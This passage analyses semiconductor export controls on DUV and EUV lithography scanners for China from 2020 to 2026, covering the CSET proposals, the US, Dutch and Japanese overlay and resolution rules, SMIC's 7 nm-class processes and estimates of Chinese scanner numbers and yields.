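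The 45 nm figure in the entry is a calculated half-pitch and is unrelated to the node name. The mistake is easy to make because most chipmakers adopted immersion at the 45 nm node, so a 45 nm limit sounds as though it starts with immersion. Khan and Flynn's description would also have been right about coverage before the 2014 change, when all ArF machines were on the list.

The error matters for policy because the maker of a machine that is not on the list normally needs no licence to export it. A government therefore cannot block those exports by refusing licences until it changes the list.

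### The EUV machine that SMIC ordered

Export control rules already covered EUV. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's most advanced chipmaker, had ordered one EUV machine from ASML, and the Dutch government licensed the sale in 2018.

Khan and Flynn cite a January 2020 Reuters article, based on unnamed sources, for what happened next. American officials first examined whether they could block the machine themselves. US law covers foreign goods if American parts make up enough of their value, normally 25% for China, but the EUV machine was below that threshold. The Trump administration then pressed the Dutch government in several rounds of talks. In July 2019, White House officials gave the visiting Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on the possible consequences of the sale. The licence had expired that summer, and the Dutch government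 did not renew it.

The Netherlands blocked EUV by letting an export licence lapse, so it did not have to pass a new rule or name China in one. It could not have stopped an immersion scanner in the same way.

Khan and Flynn expected the block to keep Chinese fabs from getting beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future. They pointed out that TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips with immersion scanners alone, but no company had gone to 5 nm without EUV. Even a fab that later obtained EUV machines, they added, would need time to reduce its error rates, as TSMC had. The argument is sound for a company that has to make money, but it does not show that getting beyond 7 nm without EUV is physically impossible.

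SMIC was far from 7 nm production at the time. In the first quarter of 2020, it earned 1.3% of its revenue from its 14 nm node and 6.5% from 28 nm, according to company figures that Khan cites. The EUV block would not restrict its progress until later.

Khan and Flynn therefore proposed going much further by cutting off all equipment for nodes of 45 nm and below. They estimated that this would reduce Chinese companies' share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Measured in transistors instead of wafers, which gives more weight to advanced fabs, their share would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

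These figures assume that China's existing machines would wear out because foreign engineers could no longer repair them. The best evidence for this is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker. When the United States imposed strict controls on it in 2018, American and Dutch equipment makers withdrew their staff at once, and work stopped at the company's new $6 billion fab. But Jinhua was still installing its machines, and a fab whose engineers have run the same scanners for years should keep them running for longer.

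### Four possible limits

In January 2021 Khan published the first detailed public comparison of places to draw the line. He worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. He compared limits at the 45, 28, 16 and 5 nm nodes, and his analysis covers all the equipment in a fab:

| Limit | Equipment it would target | Cost of chips still possible, relative to 5 nm | Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 forecast | Khan's forecast of its effect |
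|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Mainly immersion scanners | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderate, in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion scanners, tools for new transistor materials | 13 times | $7.5 billion | High, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm and below | Tools for newer transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion | High, in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | EUV scanners | Less than 2 times | None | High in the long term, but perhaps too narrow to matter |

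The cost column shows how much worse off China would be with the best chips it could still make. The multiples come from a CSET cost model. Khan and Flynn's version of the model adds the cost of making a fixed number of transistors to the cost of running them for three years. Older chips cost more because they need more silicon and use more electricity for the same work.

A 45 nm limit has the largest multiple, but Khan rated its effect as only moderate. SMIC already used immersion scanners for its 40 nm node, and Chinese companies had plenty of capacity there that a new control could not take away. They were also developing their own equipment for this range and for 28 nm. Khan thought a comprehensive set of Chinese tools for 28 nm and above would take years. He saw no comparable effort below 16 nm, so he expected a limit there to last longer.

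The market column shows a drawback of the broader limits, which would affect more equipment sales. Khan put total spending on fab equipment in China in 2021 at $13.2 billion. A 45 nm limit would have affected 73% of that, a 28 nm limit 56% and a 16 nm limit 8%. He estimated that equipment makers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would lose $6.3 billion in gross margin over two years with a limit at 28 nm, compared with $920 million at 16 nm. He assumed the losses would then end, because fabs in other countries would expand to meet the same demand and buy the same machines.

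Khan called the 45 nm limit the boldest option and judged that 28 or 16 nm would remain effective for longer. He treated 5 nm as a fallback in case China learned to make most equipment but not EUV. His figures seem to favor 16 nm, because moving the limit there from 28 nm would spare 85% of the affected sales and still leave China with chips that cost five times as much to make and use.

### Why Khan started with lithography

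Officials who set a node limit must still decide which machines to control. Khan compared controlling only lithography tools, only the other important tools, or both. He considered controlling lithography alone the simplest and most precise option, because he regarded lithography tools as highly specific to particular nodes. A fab that cannot buy the scanners for a node has no reason to buy the etching and deposition tools that go with them, so officials would not need to control those separately. Because many of the other tools serve a wide range of nodes, a licensing officer would have to check which fab was buying them.

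Controlling lithography also required the fewest partner countries. Only the Netherlands makes EUV scanners, and only the Netherlands and Japan make competitive immersion scanners. Khan proposed controlling these two types and called them China's most important chokepoints. He left out dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines, which he described as supporting older nodes. He also wanted Japan to control the machines that coat and develop the resist for immersion and EUV, and the United States and Germany to ensure that their controls covered the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers inside EUV scanners.

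Khan's claim about nodes is only half right. EUV does correspond to a limit, at about 5 nm. But immersion scanners print the critical layers of every node from 45 to 7 nm, so a ban on them is a 45 nm limit whatever the government intends. His table lists no scanner type specific to 16 nm. The tools that distinguish that node are mostly etching and deposition tools, which make transistors with raised fins. To enforce a 16 nm limit through lithography, a government has to distinguish some immersion scanners from others or license them according to the fab that will use them.

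Khan saw two weaknesses in controlling lithography alone. China could respond by spending billions of dollars a year on that one technology, and if it succeeded, it could import everything else. Developing every kind of tool at once would be far harder. The Netherlands and Japan would also lose sales, while the United States, which makes no such scanners, would lose little. For both reasons, he argued for controlling American equipment as well if all three countries would join. If the Dutch would not, he suggested that the United States and Japan control only the other tools, although he expected that to work for a shorter time.

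Khan attached several conditions to any of these plans. Governments should refuse licences to Chinese fabs as a rule, because officials who decided case by case usually approved them. They should act together, since a Chinese buyer refused by one country would turn to another. He proposed agreeing on this in a smaller group of chip-producing countries rather than in Wassenaar, where all 42 members, including Russia, would have to consent. Fabs in China that belonged to American, Taiwanese or South Korean companies could keep buying if they followed the rules.

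Khan cited the Soviet Union as a warning about weak enforcement. The US Central Intelligence Agency estimated in 1986 that the country had spent $2 billion since the early 1970s to acquire more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, despite the controls. The agency thought the Soviet lag of eight to nine years would have grown by another decade without Western technology. Khan considered large-scale smuggling less likely now, because a modern machine fills a room, breaks easily and usually needs the manufacturer's staff to install it.

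### The forecasts in hindsight

As of late 2026, the 7 nm ceiling looks like a fair forecast of where progress would become difficult, but SMIC has since made 7 nm chips with immersion scanners and gone somewhat beyond 7 nm. Khan's doubt that a limit at 5 nm would restrict China enough was therefore justified. He also predicted that China would need at least ten years to develop a commercial EUV machine, if it ever did. Nearly six years later, Chinese engineers have only a prototype in development. Khan and Flynn expected equipment makers to find other buyers, and they were right about EUV, since ASML expects more demand than it can meet. Their larger prediction, that China's advanced fabs would wither without foreign machines and repairs, has not been properly tested, because immersion scanners continued to reach China after 2021.

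## Export controls of 2022 to 2024: a line between immersion scanners

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of equipment to China's advanced fabs, but it did not change the lithography entry on its control list, so immersion scanners remained unlisted. Over the next two years the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all added immersion scanners to their lists. The best models have had the same aperture since 2007, so resolution cannot be used to tell new ones from old ones, and the Dutch and American rules use overlay instead.

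### Controlling the fab instead of the machine

The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also covers AI chips and supercomputers. For most chipmaking equipment, the need for a licence depends on the fab that will receive it. A Chinese fab counts as advanced if it makes any of these chips:

- logic chips at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with transistors that rise above the silicon surface, such as fins
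- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash with 128 or more layers

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gathered these criteria into one definition. Its notes tie the node figures to an industry roadmap from 2016, so a chipmaker cannot avoid the rule by renaming its process. Exporters have to calculate the DRAM half-pitch by dividing the area of one memory cell by 4, 6 or 8, depending on the cell's layout, and taking the square root. With a factor of 6, an 18 nm half-pitch corresponds to a cell of 1,944 nm².

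An exporter needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knows that the item will help make chips in a building in China where advanced production takes place. The rule covers i-line steppers as well as new etching machines. An exporter that does not know which node the fab runs still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology, and it commits a violation if it deliberately avoids finding out.

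Companies complained that this was hard to apply because suppliers of parts and materials often do not know where their goods end up, and two exporters could reach different conclusions about the same fab. The companies asked for a public list of advanced fabs. The Bureau said it would add more companies to its Entity List, which sets licence requirements for particular foreign buyers, but that exporters would still have to investigate everyone else. Another commenter warned that a Chinese chipmaker could resell its equipment to a military manufacturer. The Bureau replied that such transfers already need a licence and that equipment makers usually have staff on site. On-site staff are a better safeguard for scanners than for simpler tools, since a scanner depends on its maker's engineers.

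The rule's main weakness in lithography was that no American company makes immersion scanners. ASML could still ship them from the Netherlands as long as American parts made up no more than 25% of their value. The rule affected ASML's staff more directly. American citizens now needed a licence to ship or service even a wholly foreign machine for an advanced Chinese fab, and ASML told its American employees to stop supporting customers in China. In 2023 the Bureau exempted Americans working for companies based in allied countries, because those countries had their own controls or might soon introduce them.

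In 2010, the Wassenaar members chose the K factor of 0.35 that kept immersion scanners off the list. The 2022 rule only left that figure in place, though Graphien blames the rule for it.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

The United States needed the countries that make the scanners to control their export too. In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington. The three governments never published it, so the rules that followed are the best guide to what they agreed.

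The Dutch rule appeared on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. The official text, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), forbids the export of certain chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. For scanners with light of 193 nm or longer, it sets two conditions:

- a minimum resolvable feature size of 45 nm or less, calculated with a K of 0.25
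- a maximum dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less

A scanner needs a licence only if it meets both criteria, because the rule joins them with "en" ("and"). The rule also covers some deposition equipment, EUV pellicles, and the software and technology that go with the listed machines.

In its official explanation, the Government of the Netherlands said that chips with an advanced architecture can contribute to advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, so it wanted to check the buyer and the intended use before each export. It expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that. It described the measure as "country-neutral" in its English announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Legally, the measure applies to every destination outside the European Union, including fabs in both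 the United States and China.

Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* reported that ASML had confirmed it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and later models, and predicted that the government would refuse licences for Chinese customers. The rule also lets the minister withdraw a granted licence for reasons of foreign or security policy. Around the start of 2024 the government partly revoked a licence under which ASML had been shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners to China.

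Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023, several weeks before the Dutch one. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in a footnote that the rule added "ArF-wet lithography equipment" to Japan's control list for all regions. "ArF-wet" means ArF immersion, and Nikon is the only company in Japan that makes these scanners. The footnote mentions no overlay limit. If Japan controls all ArF immersion scanners, its rule covers older models that the Dutch rule does not cover.

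### What a K of 0.25 changes

With K at its physical minimum, the formula now gives the finest half-pitch the optics could ever print. Solving it for the aperture shows where a 45 nm limit falls with 193 nm light:

**NA = K × wavelength / limit = 0.25 × 193 / 45 = 1.07**

| Machine | NA | Feature size with K = 0.25 (nm) | 45 nm or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ArF | 0.93 | 51.9 | No |
| Nikon NSR-S609B (2006) | 1.07 | 45.1 | No, by a tenth of a nanometre |
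| ASML XT:1700i (2006) | 1.20 | 40.2 | Yes |
| Nikon NSR-S610C | 1.30 | 37.1 | Yes |
| ASML immersion scanners since 2007 | 1.35 | 35.7 | Yes |

The limit separates dry scanners from immersion scanners almost perfectly. Even a dry lens with an NA of 1, the theoretical maximum, would have a calculated feature size of 48 nm, which is above the limit. The only immersion scanners that are not covered are those with unusually small apertures, such as the early development tools and Nikon's first production model. Graphien notes that a lithographer would have written a maximum aperture into the rule, which would have the same effect for ArF machines and cause less confusion.

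An immersion scanner from 2007 and one from 2024 get the same result on the resolution test, so the overlay test has to separate newer models from older ones.

### The American rule of October 2023, clause by clause

The United States adopted the Dutch resolution test in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, but it extended the overlay test to cover more scanners. The lithography entry, still numbered 3B001.f.1, now covers any stepper or scanner that meets either of these clauses:

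- **f.1.a:** its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm
- **f.1.b:** its light has a wavelength of 193 nm or longer, and it meets both of these conditions:
  - **f.1.b.1:** a minimum resolvable feature size of 45 nm or less, with a K of 0.25
  - **f.1.b.2:** a maximum dedicated chuck overlay that is either 1.50 nm or less (clause **a**), or more than 1.50 nm but no more than 2.4 nm (clause **b**)

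Clause f.1.a is the old control on EUV. Clause f.1.b covers a scanner only if it meets both the resolution and overlay limits, because the text requires "all of the following". Graphien read the resolution limit as a separate ban and warned that it could cover every immersion scanner, even the long-discontinued XT:1700i. That machine's 40 nm resolution meets the limit, but its 7 nm overlay keeps it off the list. Graphien also wrote that the Dutch government had not enforced its own resolution limit when it let the NXT:1980Di go to China. But f.1.b did not cover the 1980Di, because its specified overlay is above 1.50 nm.

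The Bureau split what could have been a single limit of 2.4 nm into clauses a and b so that it could attach an extra provision to clause b alone. Under this provision, which lawyers call a zero de minimis rule, a scanner in clause b's range falls under US jurisdiction if it contains any American parts and is going to make advanced logic chips. Previously, American parts had to make up 25% of the scanner's value. ASML's immersion scanners can easily contain American parts because its American subsidiary Cymer supplies scanner lasers.

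The provision exempts scanners from a country with an equivalent control. The Netherlands already required a license for scanners at or below 1.50 nm, so the Bureau did not need to claim jurisdiction over those. Scanners between 1.50 and 2.4 nm still needed no license under Dutch law, and the American rule covered them. Japan had listed immersion scanners in July, so the Bureau named it in the footnote as a country with its own control.

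The Bureau's summary of the provision refers to advanced chips in general, but the legal text refers only to the logic part of the definition. Under this provision, ASML could therefore still send an NXT:1980Di to a Chinese DRAM or flash fab without an American licence, provided American parts made up no more than 25% of the scanner's value.

Clause f.1.b applies to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Belarus. Officials normally refuse a licence for an advanced Chinese fab. They normally grant one if the buyer is a company based in an allied country, or if a comparable foreign machine outside US jurisdiction is available. For a fab that makes only older chips, they decide case by case. The American rule thus combines a limit on the machine with a check on the fab, so officials can treat two identical scanners differently.

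### Which scanners fall on which side

The table sorts ASML's immersion scanners by same-machine overlay. The figures for the XT models follow a less strict definition than the one in the rules, but they are too far above the limits for the difference to matter.

| Model | First shipped | Same-machine overlay (nm) | Position under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| XT:1700i | 2006 | 7 | Above 2.4 nm, free |
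| XT:1900i | 2007 | 4.6 | Above 2.4 nm, free |
| XT:1950i | 2008 | 3.5 | Above 2.4 nm, free |
| NXT:1950i | 2009 | 2.5 | Above 2.4 nm, free |
| NXT:1965Ci | about 2013 | 2.5 | Above 2.4 nm, free |
| NXT:1970Ci | about 2013 | about 2 | Between the limits |
| NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.6 | Between the limits |
| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.4 | Below 1.50 nm |
| NXT:2050i | 2020 | 1.0 | Below 1.50 nm |
| NXT:2100i | 2022 | 0.9 | Below 1.50 nm |
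| NXT:2150i | 2024 | below 0.9 | Below 1.50 nm |

The limits of 1.50 nm and 2.4 nm are each 0.1 nm, or about half the diameter of a silicon atom, below the specification of a well-known model (1.6 nm for the 1980Di and 2.5 nm for the 1965Ci). No step in chipmaking suddenly becomes possible at either limit, so officials probably chose the numbers to separate existing products.

The margins are small enough that whether a scanner is controlled can depend on how its overlay is determined. ASML gave a figure of 1.2 nm for the 1980Di at launch, so some of these scanners would fall below 1.50 nm if officials measured each one instead of reading its specification. The rules refer to a "maximum" overlay, which fits a guaranteed figure better than the best result in a test.

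The Dutch and American definitions of "dedicated chuck overlay" are also looser than the name implies. They require a wafer to return to the same scanner, but not necessarily to the same one of its two chucks. Measuring across both chucks would normally give a slightly larger error, which could matter for a scanner just below a limit.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with the 1980Di and older scanners, which the 1.50 nm limit did not cover. The limit therefore started one model too late to prevent 7 nm production. The American limit of 2.4 nm added the 1980Di, but only for sales made after the limit took effect.

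### The regulators' reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security defends the lithography limits in the introduction to the 2023 rule. It argues that immersion scanners have advanced and that better overlay reduces edge placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge lands and where it should be. Its claim that this improves resolution is imprecise. Better overlay lets a fab divide a pattern more finely among several exposures, but it does not change how fine a detail one exposure can print.

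The Bureau says that the newly listed equipment, with limited exceptions, is used only to make logic chips at 16/14 nm and below or with non-planar transistors, which is doubtful for scanners between the two overlay limits. Immersion scanners have printed critical layers since the 45 nm node, and a 28 nm fab can use a 1980Di for its speed. The Bureau's policy of deciding case by case on fabs that make older chips suggests that it expected such fabs to buy these scanners.

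The Bureau's broader reasons are military. Advanced chips help with nuclear and hypersonic weapons, cyberweapons, electronic warfare and AI for military decisions. The Bureau cites China's aim of having armed forces by 2027 that could deter American intervention in a crisis over Taiwan. It also cites China's policy of military-civil fusion, which blurs the line between companies and the armed forces and makes a buyer's promise of civilian use hard to trust. The Bureau controls equipment as well as finished chips partly because China plans to build its own supply of advanced chips.

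The Bureau received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. Many objected that the United States had acted alone, and that foreign customers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. The Bureau replied that the threat was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that it expected the arrangement's members to adopt the controls later. It described its approach as a "scalpel". That description fits the overlay limits, which exempt older immersion scanners and all dry ones, better than it fits the requirement for a licence to send any ordinary item to an advanced fab.

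The zero de minimis rule partly addresses the worry that manufacturers will design out American parts to escape US jurisdiction. A manufacturer would have to replace all its American components, rather than only some of them as under a 25% threshold.

### Why engineers doubt the overlay limits

The legal measure describes keeping each wafer on one scanner, which fabs normally avoid because they prefer to spread wafers across a matched group. Graphien argues that this is less risky than it sounds. The usual objection is that a broken scanner holds up every wafer tied to it, but immersion scanners are available more than 97% of the time and can run for months without intervention. At 97%, a machine is out of service for about 22 hours a month. ASML's engineers arrive within hours of a serious failure, under expensive service contracts. A fab needs to dedicate scanners only for the few layers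 with the tightest alignment and can run the other layers on any free machine.

ASML's specifications show how much a fab can gain. The right-hand columns compare the errors with the 20 nm gap between the tightest wires at TSMC's 7 nm node:

| Model | Overlay on one chuck (nm) | Overlay across matched machines (nm) | Share of the gap, one chuck | Share of the gap, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 | 4.5 | 13% | 23% |
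| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 | 2.5 | 8% | 13% |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 | 1.3 | 5% | 7% |

A fab that keeps each wafer on one chuck of a 1965Ci gets the same 2.5 nm overlay as a fab that sends wafers freely among matched 1980Dis, though only the 1965Ci is free of both limits. These figures leave out errors from etching and other steps, and the 1965Ci is slower. Still, scheduling wafers differently can make up for the difference in overlay between two models on opposite sides of the 2.4 nm limit.

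Extra alignment measurements and reprinting improve overlay further. Reprinting works well because the fab knows exactly how far off the first attempt was and can correct for it. Ordinary chipmakers use both methods sparingly because of the cost, but a chipmaker with state support can afford to use them more often.

Graphien nevertheless concluded in October 2023 that the 2.4 nm limit would probably block 7 and 10 nm logic, though not 14 nm. The conclusion about 14 nm is well supported, because the gap between wires at a 64 nm pitch is 32 nm, and even the 1965Ci's matched error of 4.5 nm takes up only 14% of it. The forecast for 7 nm looks too strong, because the techniques Graphien describes would help there too. The limit makes 7 nm production slower and more expensive for a fab that has to start with older scanners, but it has no effect on scanners a fab already owns.

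Software is another weak point in the controls. Graphien expected ASML to ship 1980Dis to restricted Chinese customers with software that worsened their overlay, rather than design a new scanner. ASML could restore the original performance if governments later relaxed the rules or another chipmaker bought the machine. A 1980Di limited to 2.5 nm overlay would meet the American rule on paper but have the same stages and sensors as an unrestricted one. The Dutch and American rules partly address this by also controlling software for the listed scanners. That gives governments grounds to require a licence for the update that lifts the restriction, but they still have to prevent someone from installing it without permission.

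Overlay limits do little to restrict 3D NAND flash because, as Graphien points out, its makers can keep stacking layers with any immersion scanner. A limit on resolution alone would hurt them more. Graphien estimates that capping the aperture at 1.1 would leave the Chinese flash maker YMTC about 20% behind its rivals in memory capacity, even if it stacked as many layers, and would force it to replace its masks. Lowering the aperture from 1.35 to 1.1 would also put the finest printable lines about 23% further apart. But the 2023 rules do not cap the aperture, so YMTC could still buy full-aperture scanners with an overlay above 2.4 nm.

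### The Dutch take over the middle range

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own rule to scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) explains that these machines can also help make chips for advanced military uses. The change took effect the next day to limit disruption for the industry, which the ministry had consulted. The ministry expected nine more licence applications at first and five a year after that.

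ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The American rule had prepared for this with its exception for countries with their own control. Responsibility changed as follows for ASML scanners going to Chinese fabs, if American parts made up no more than 25% of their value:

| Period | NXT:2000i and later | NXT:1970i and 1980i for advanced logic | NXT:1970i and 1980i for other chips | Older immersion scanners |
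|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2023 | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| September to mid-November 2023 | Dutch | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Mid-November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | Dutch | American | No licence | No licence |
| From 7 September 2024 | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch | No licence |

The handover brought more sales under control because the Dutch rule applies whatever the fab makes. A Chinese fab making mature-node chips, which could previously buy a 1980i freely, now needed the Dutch government to approve the sale. Sales need not fall as a result. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) states that officials will judge each application separately and that the measure is not an export ban.

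In December 2024 the United States kept both overlay limits and extended controls to equipment that improves the performance of immersion scanners after delivery. This affects ASML's upgrades of older NXT machines. The new rule also widened US jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains chips made with American technology, as nearly all such equipment does. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, so ASML and Nikon continued to deal mainly with their own governments.

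The Netherlands followed in January 2025 with changes that took effect on 1 April. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) extends controls to equipment that raises the output of a listed scanner by at least 1%. For a machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour, that is fewer than three extra wafers an hour. The low threshold makes sense for multiple patterning, where a faster scanner can recover some of the time that the extra exposures take.

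The same change covers certain tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, as well as software that optimises DUV masks. The control on measuring tools addresses one of Graphien's objections, because a fab that wants to correct its alignment by measuring more now needs a licence for some of the best instruments. The control does not stop a fab from keeping a wafer on one scanner.

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) moved the 1.50 nm limit from Dutch law to the European Union's control list. The Bureau had hoped that Wassenaar would adopt such controls. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* reports that the EU update includes items that the EU's member states supported but the international control groups could not unanimously agree on.

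The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) kept immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 to 2.40 nm under national Dutch control. The division changed little for ASML, because the Dutch authorities issue the licences in both cases. Immersion scanners with an overlay above 2.40 nm remained off both lists. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to close this gap.

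## What Chinese chipmakers have produced with immersion scanners since 2022

SMIC was already making 7 nm chips with immersion scanners when the United States restricted the company's equipment purchases in October 2022. SMIC's newest process, which Huawei has used in phones since November 2025, packs transistors slightly more densely than a TSMC process that uses EUV. Teardowns have established what SMIC can make, but the share of its chips that work is much less certain, because SMIC does not publish its yields and a teardown examines only a working chip.

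### From a Bitcoin miner to Huawei's phones

In mid-2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and measures them, found the first SMIC 7 nm chip in a Bitcoin mining machine. In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, it called the chip a possible step towards a true 7 nm process with denser logic and memory cells. It then found similarities between the chip and TSMC's 7 nm process, and concluded that SMIC had used 7 nm technology. The title of that comparison, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, is misleading, because SMIC lacked EUV scanners but had immersion scanners from the Netherlands.

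The 7 nm label was open to dispute. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that the gates and the second layer of wires had the same pitches as in TSMC's 10 nm process, and that the fins were further apart than TSMC's. But pitches alone do not show whether the label was right, because a chipmaker can also increase density by making its logic cells shorter.

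In September 2023 TechInsights identified a second version of the process, N+2, in the Kirin 9000s, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. A phone processor is harder to make than a Bitcoin-mining chip, which repeats one simple circuit many times. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020 and had been buying phone processors from the American company Qualcomm.

The third version, N+3, first appeared in the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 series. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled-down 7 nm process that is still significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reports that TechInsights has since reconstructed the full set of masks, but the company sells the measurements rather than publishing them.

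The most detailed public figures come from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). In SemiAnalysis's laboratory, Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030 Pro and a MediaTek phone chip made on N6, TSMC's 6 nm process, and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. Most of the N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
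|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a logic cell (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of the lowest wires, M0 (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of the next wires, M1 (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Pitch of the third layer, M2 (nm) | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The density for N+2 is calculated on the assumption that only gate pitch and cell height changed. It is close to the 91 million transistors per square millimetre usually quoted for TSMC's first 7 nm process. N+3 has the same gate pitch as N6 but is 5% denser because its cells are shorter.

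The wire pitches fit the resolution formula well. The smallest pitch an immersion scanner can produce with double patterning is 38 nm, which is exactly the pitch of SMIC's M1 wires. Double patterning the M0 wires would require a k1 of 0.23, which is physically impossible, so SMIC must use quadruple patterning, and Ahmad and Wagner found the uneven line widths that this method tends to leave. The fins, at a pitch of about 32 nm, also appear to be made by quadruple patterning, from lines printed at a pitch of 128 nm. TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning for its tightest wires.

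A chip's cross-section cannot show which wavelength of light printed a layer. But ASML has delivered no EUV machine to China, and Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in October 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking still relies on DUV, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*.

TSMC's 5 nm process is about 20% denser than SMIC's N+3, so calling N+3 a 5 nm process overstates its density. Chips made on N+3 also use much more energy than the leading chips. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Apple has better core designs as well as newer TSMC processes, so SMIC's process accounts for only part of that gap.

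### How many scanners China has

Chinese chipmakers bought more equipment after the 2022 controls. Their purchases from the five leading American and allied suppliers reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66% from 2022, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to an Economist article that the Hindustan Times republished in December 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, China provided 19% of ASML's revenue, a slightly different measure because it includes servicing.

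The best-documented year for immersion scanner sales is 2024, when ASML sold 129. CNAS puts Chinese buyers' share of those sales at 70%, or about 90 scanners.

Estimates of the total number of machines appear to conflict, mainly because they count different things. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), based on reporting by the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, puts the number of DUV machines running in Chinese fabs at more than 300. The Economist cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Both use the term "DUV", but their figures make sense only for immersion scanners, because a count that included dry machines would be far higher. ASML sold 393 dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines in 2024 and 2025 alone, and Chinese fabs were the main buyers.

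Spending figures also support this. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. At roughly $90 million each, ASML's average price for an immersion scanner, that would be about 145 machines. If the stock has grown from under 170 at the end of 2023 to 340, and about 90 scanners arrived in 2024, then about 80 or more must have arrived in 2025 and 2026.

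The 1,400 figure that also circulates is ASML's own count for China from 2023. It includes lithography machines of every generation and the company's measuring tools, so it has little bearing on advanced chips.

### Yield and cost

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, write that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. Their only source is a TechPowerUp news item from March 2025, eight months before the first phone with an N+3 chip went on sale, so the figures were forecasts. The cost figure presumably refers to a whole wafer. If a wafer costs 45% more and only 20% of its chips work, instead of 80%, each working chip costs nearly six times as much.

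The Economist, citing industry insiders, gives a yield of about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. This estimate is more recent but also anonymous, and the magazine doesn't specify the process or chip size. If wafers cost the same 45% extra, a working chip would cost about three times as much as TSMC's.

Chip size matters a great deal, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random:

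**yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)**

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, assumes for illustration that 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² Kirin phone chips work. That implies 0.26 defects per cm². The table applies this rate to the dies (pieces of silicon) in Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, and repeats the calculation assuming that 40% of the phone chips work.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Good dies, if phone chips yield 70% | Good dies, if phone chips yield 40% |
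|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 321 (70%) | 184 (40%) |
| Ascend 950, one of two | 400 | 143 | 51 (35%) | 10 (7%) |
| Ascend 910C, one of two | 665 | 80 | 14 (18%) | 1 (1%) |

With a defect rate of 0.26, the yield is 18% for the 910C's die and 35% for the 950's. The published figures of 20% and 40% could therefore both be roughly right, but for different dies. The Economist's figure is unlikely to refer to phone chips, since an Ascend 910C would then be almost impossible to make. Real AI chips have somewhat higher yields than the model predicts, because designers can switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip.

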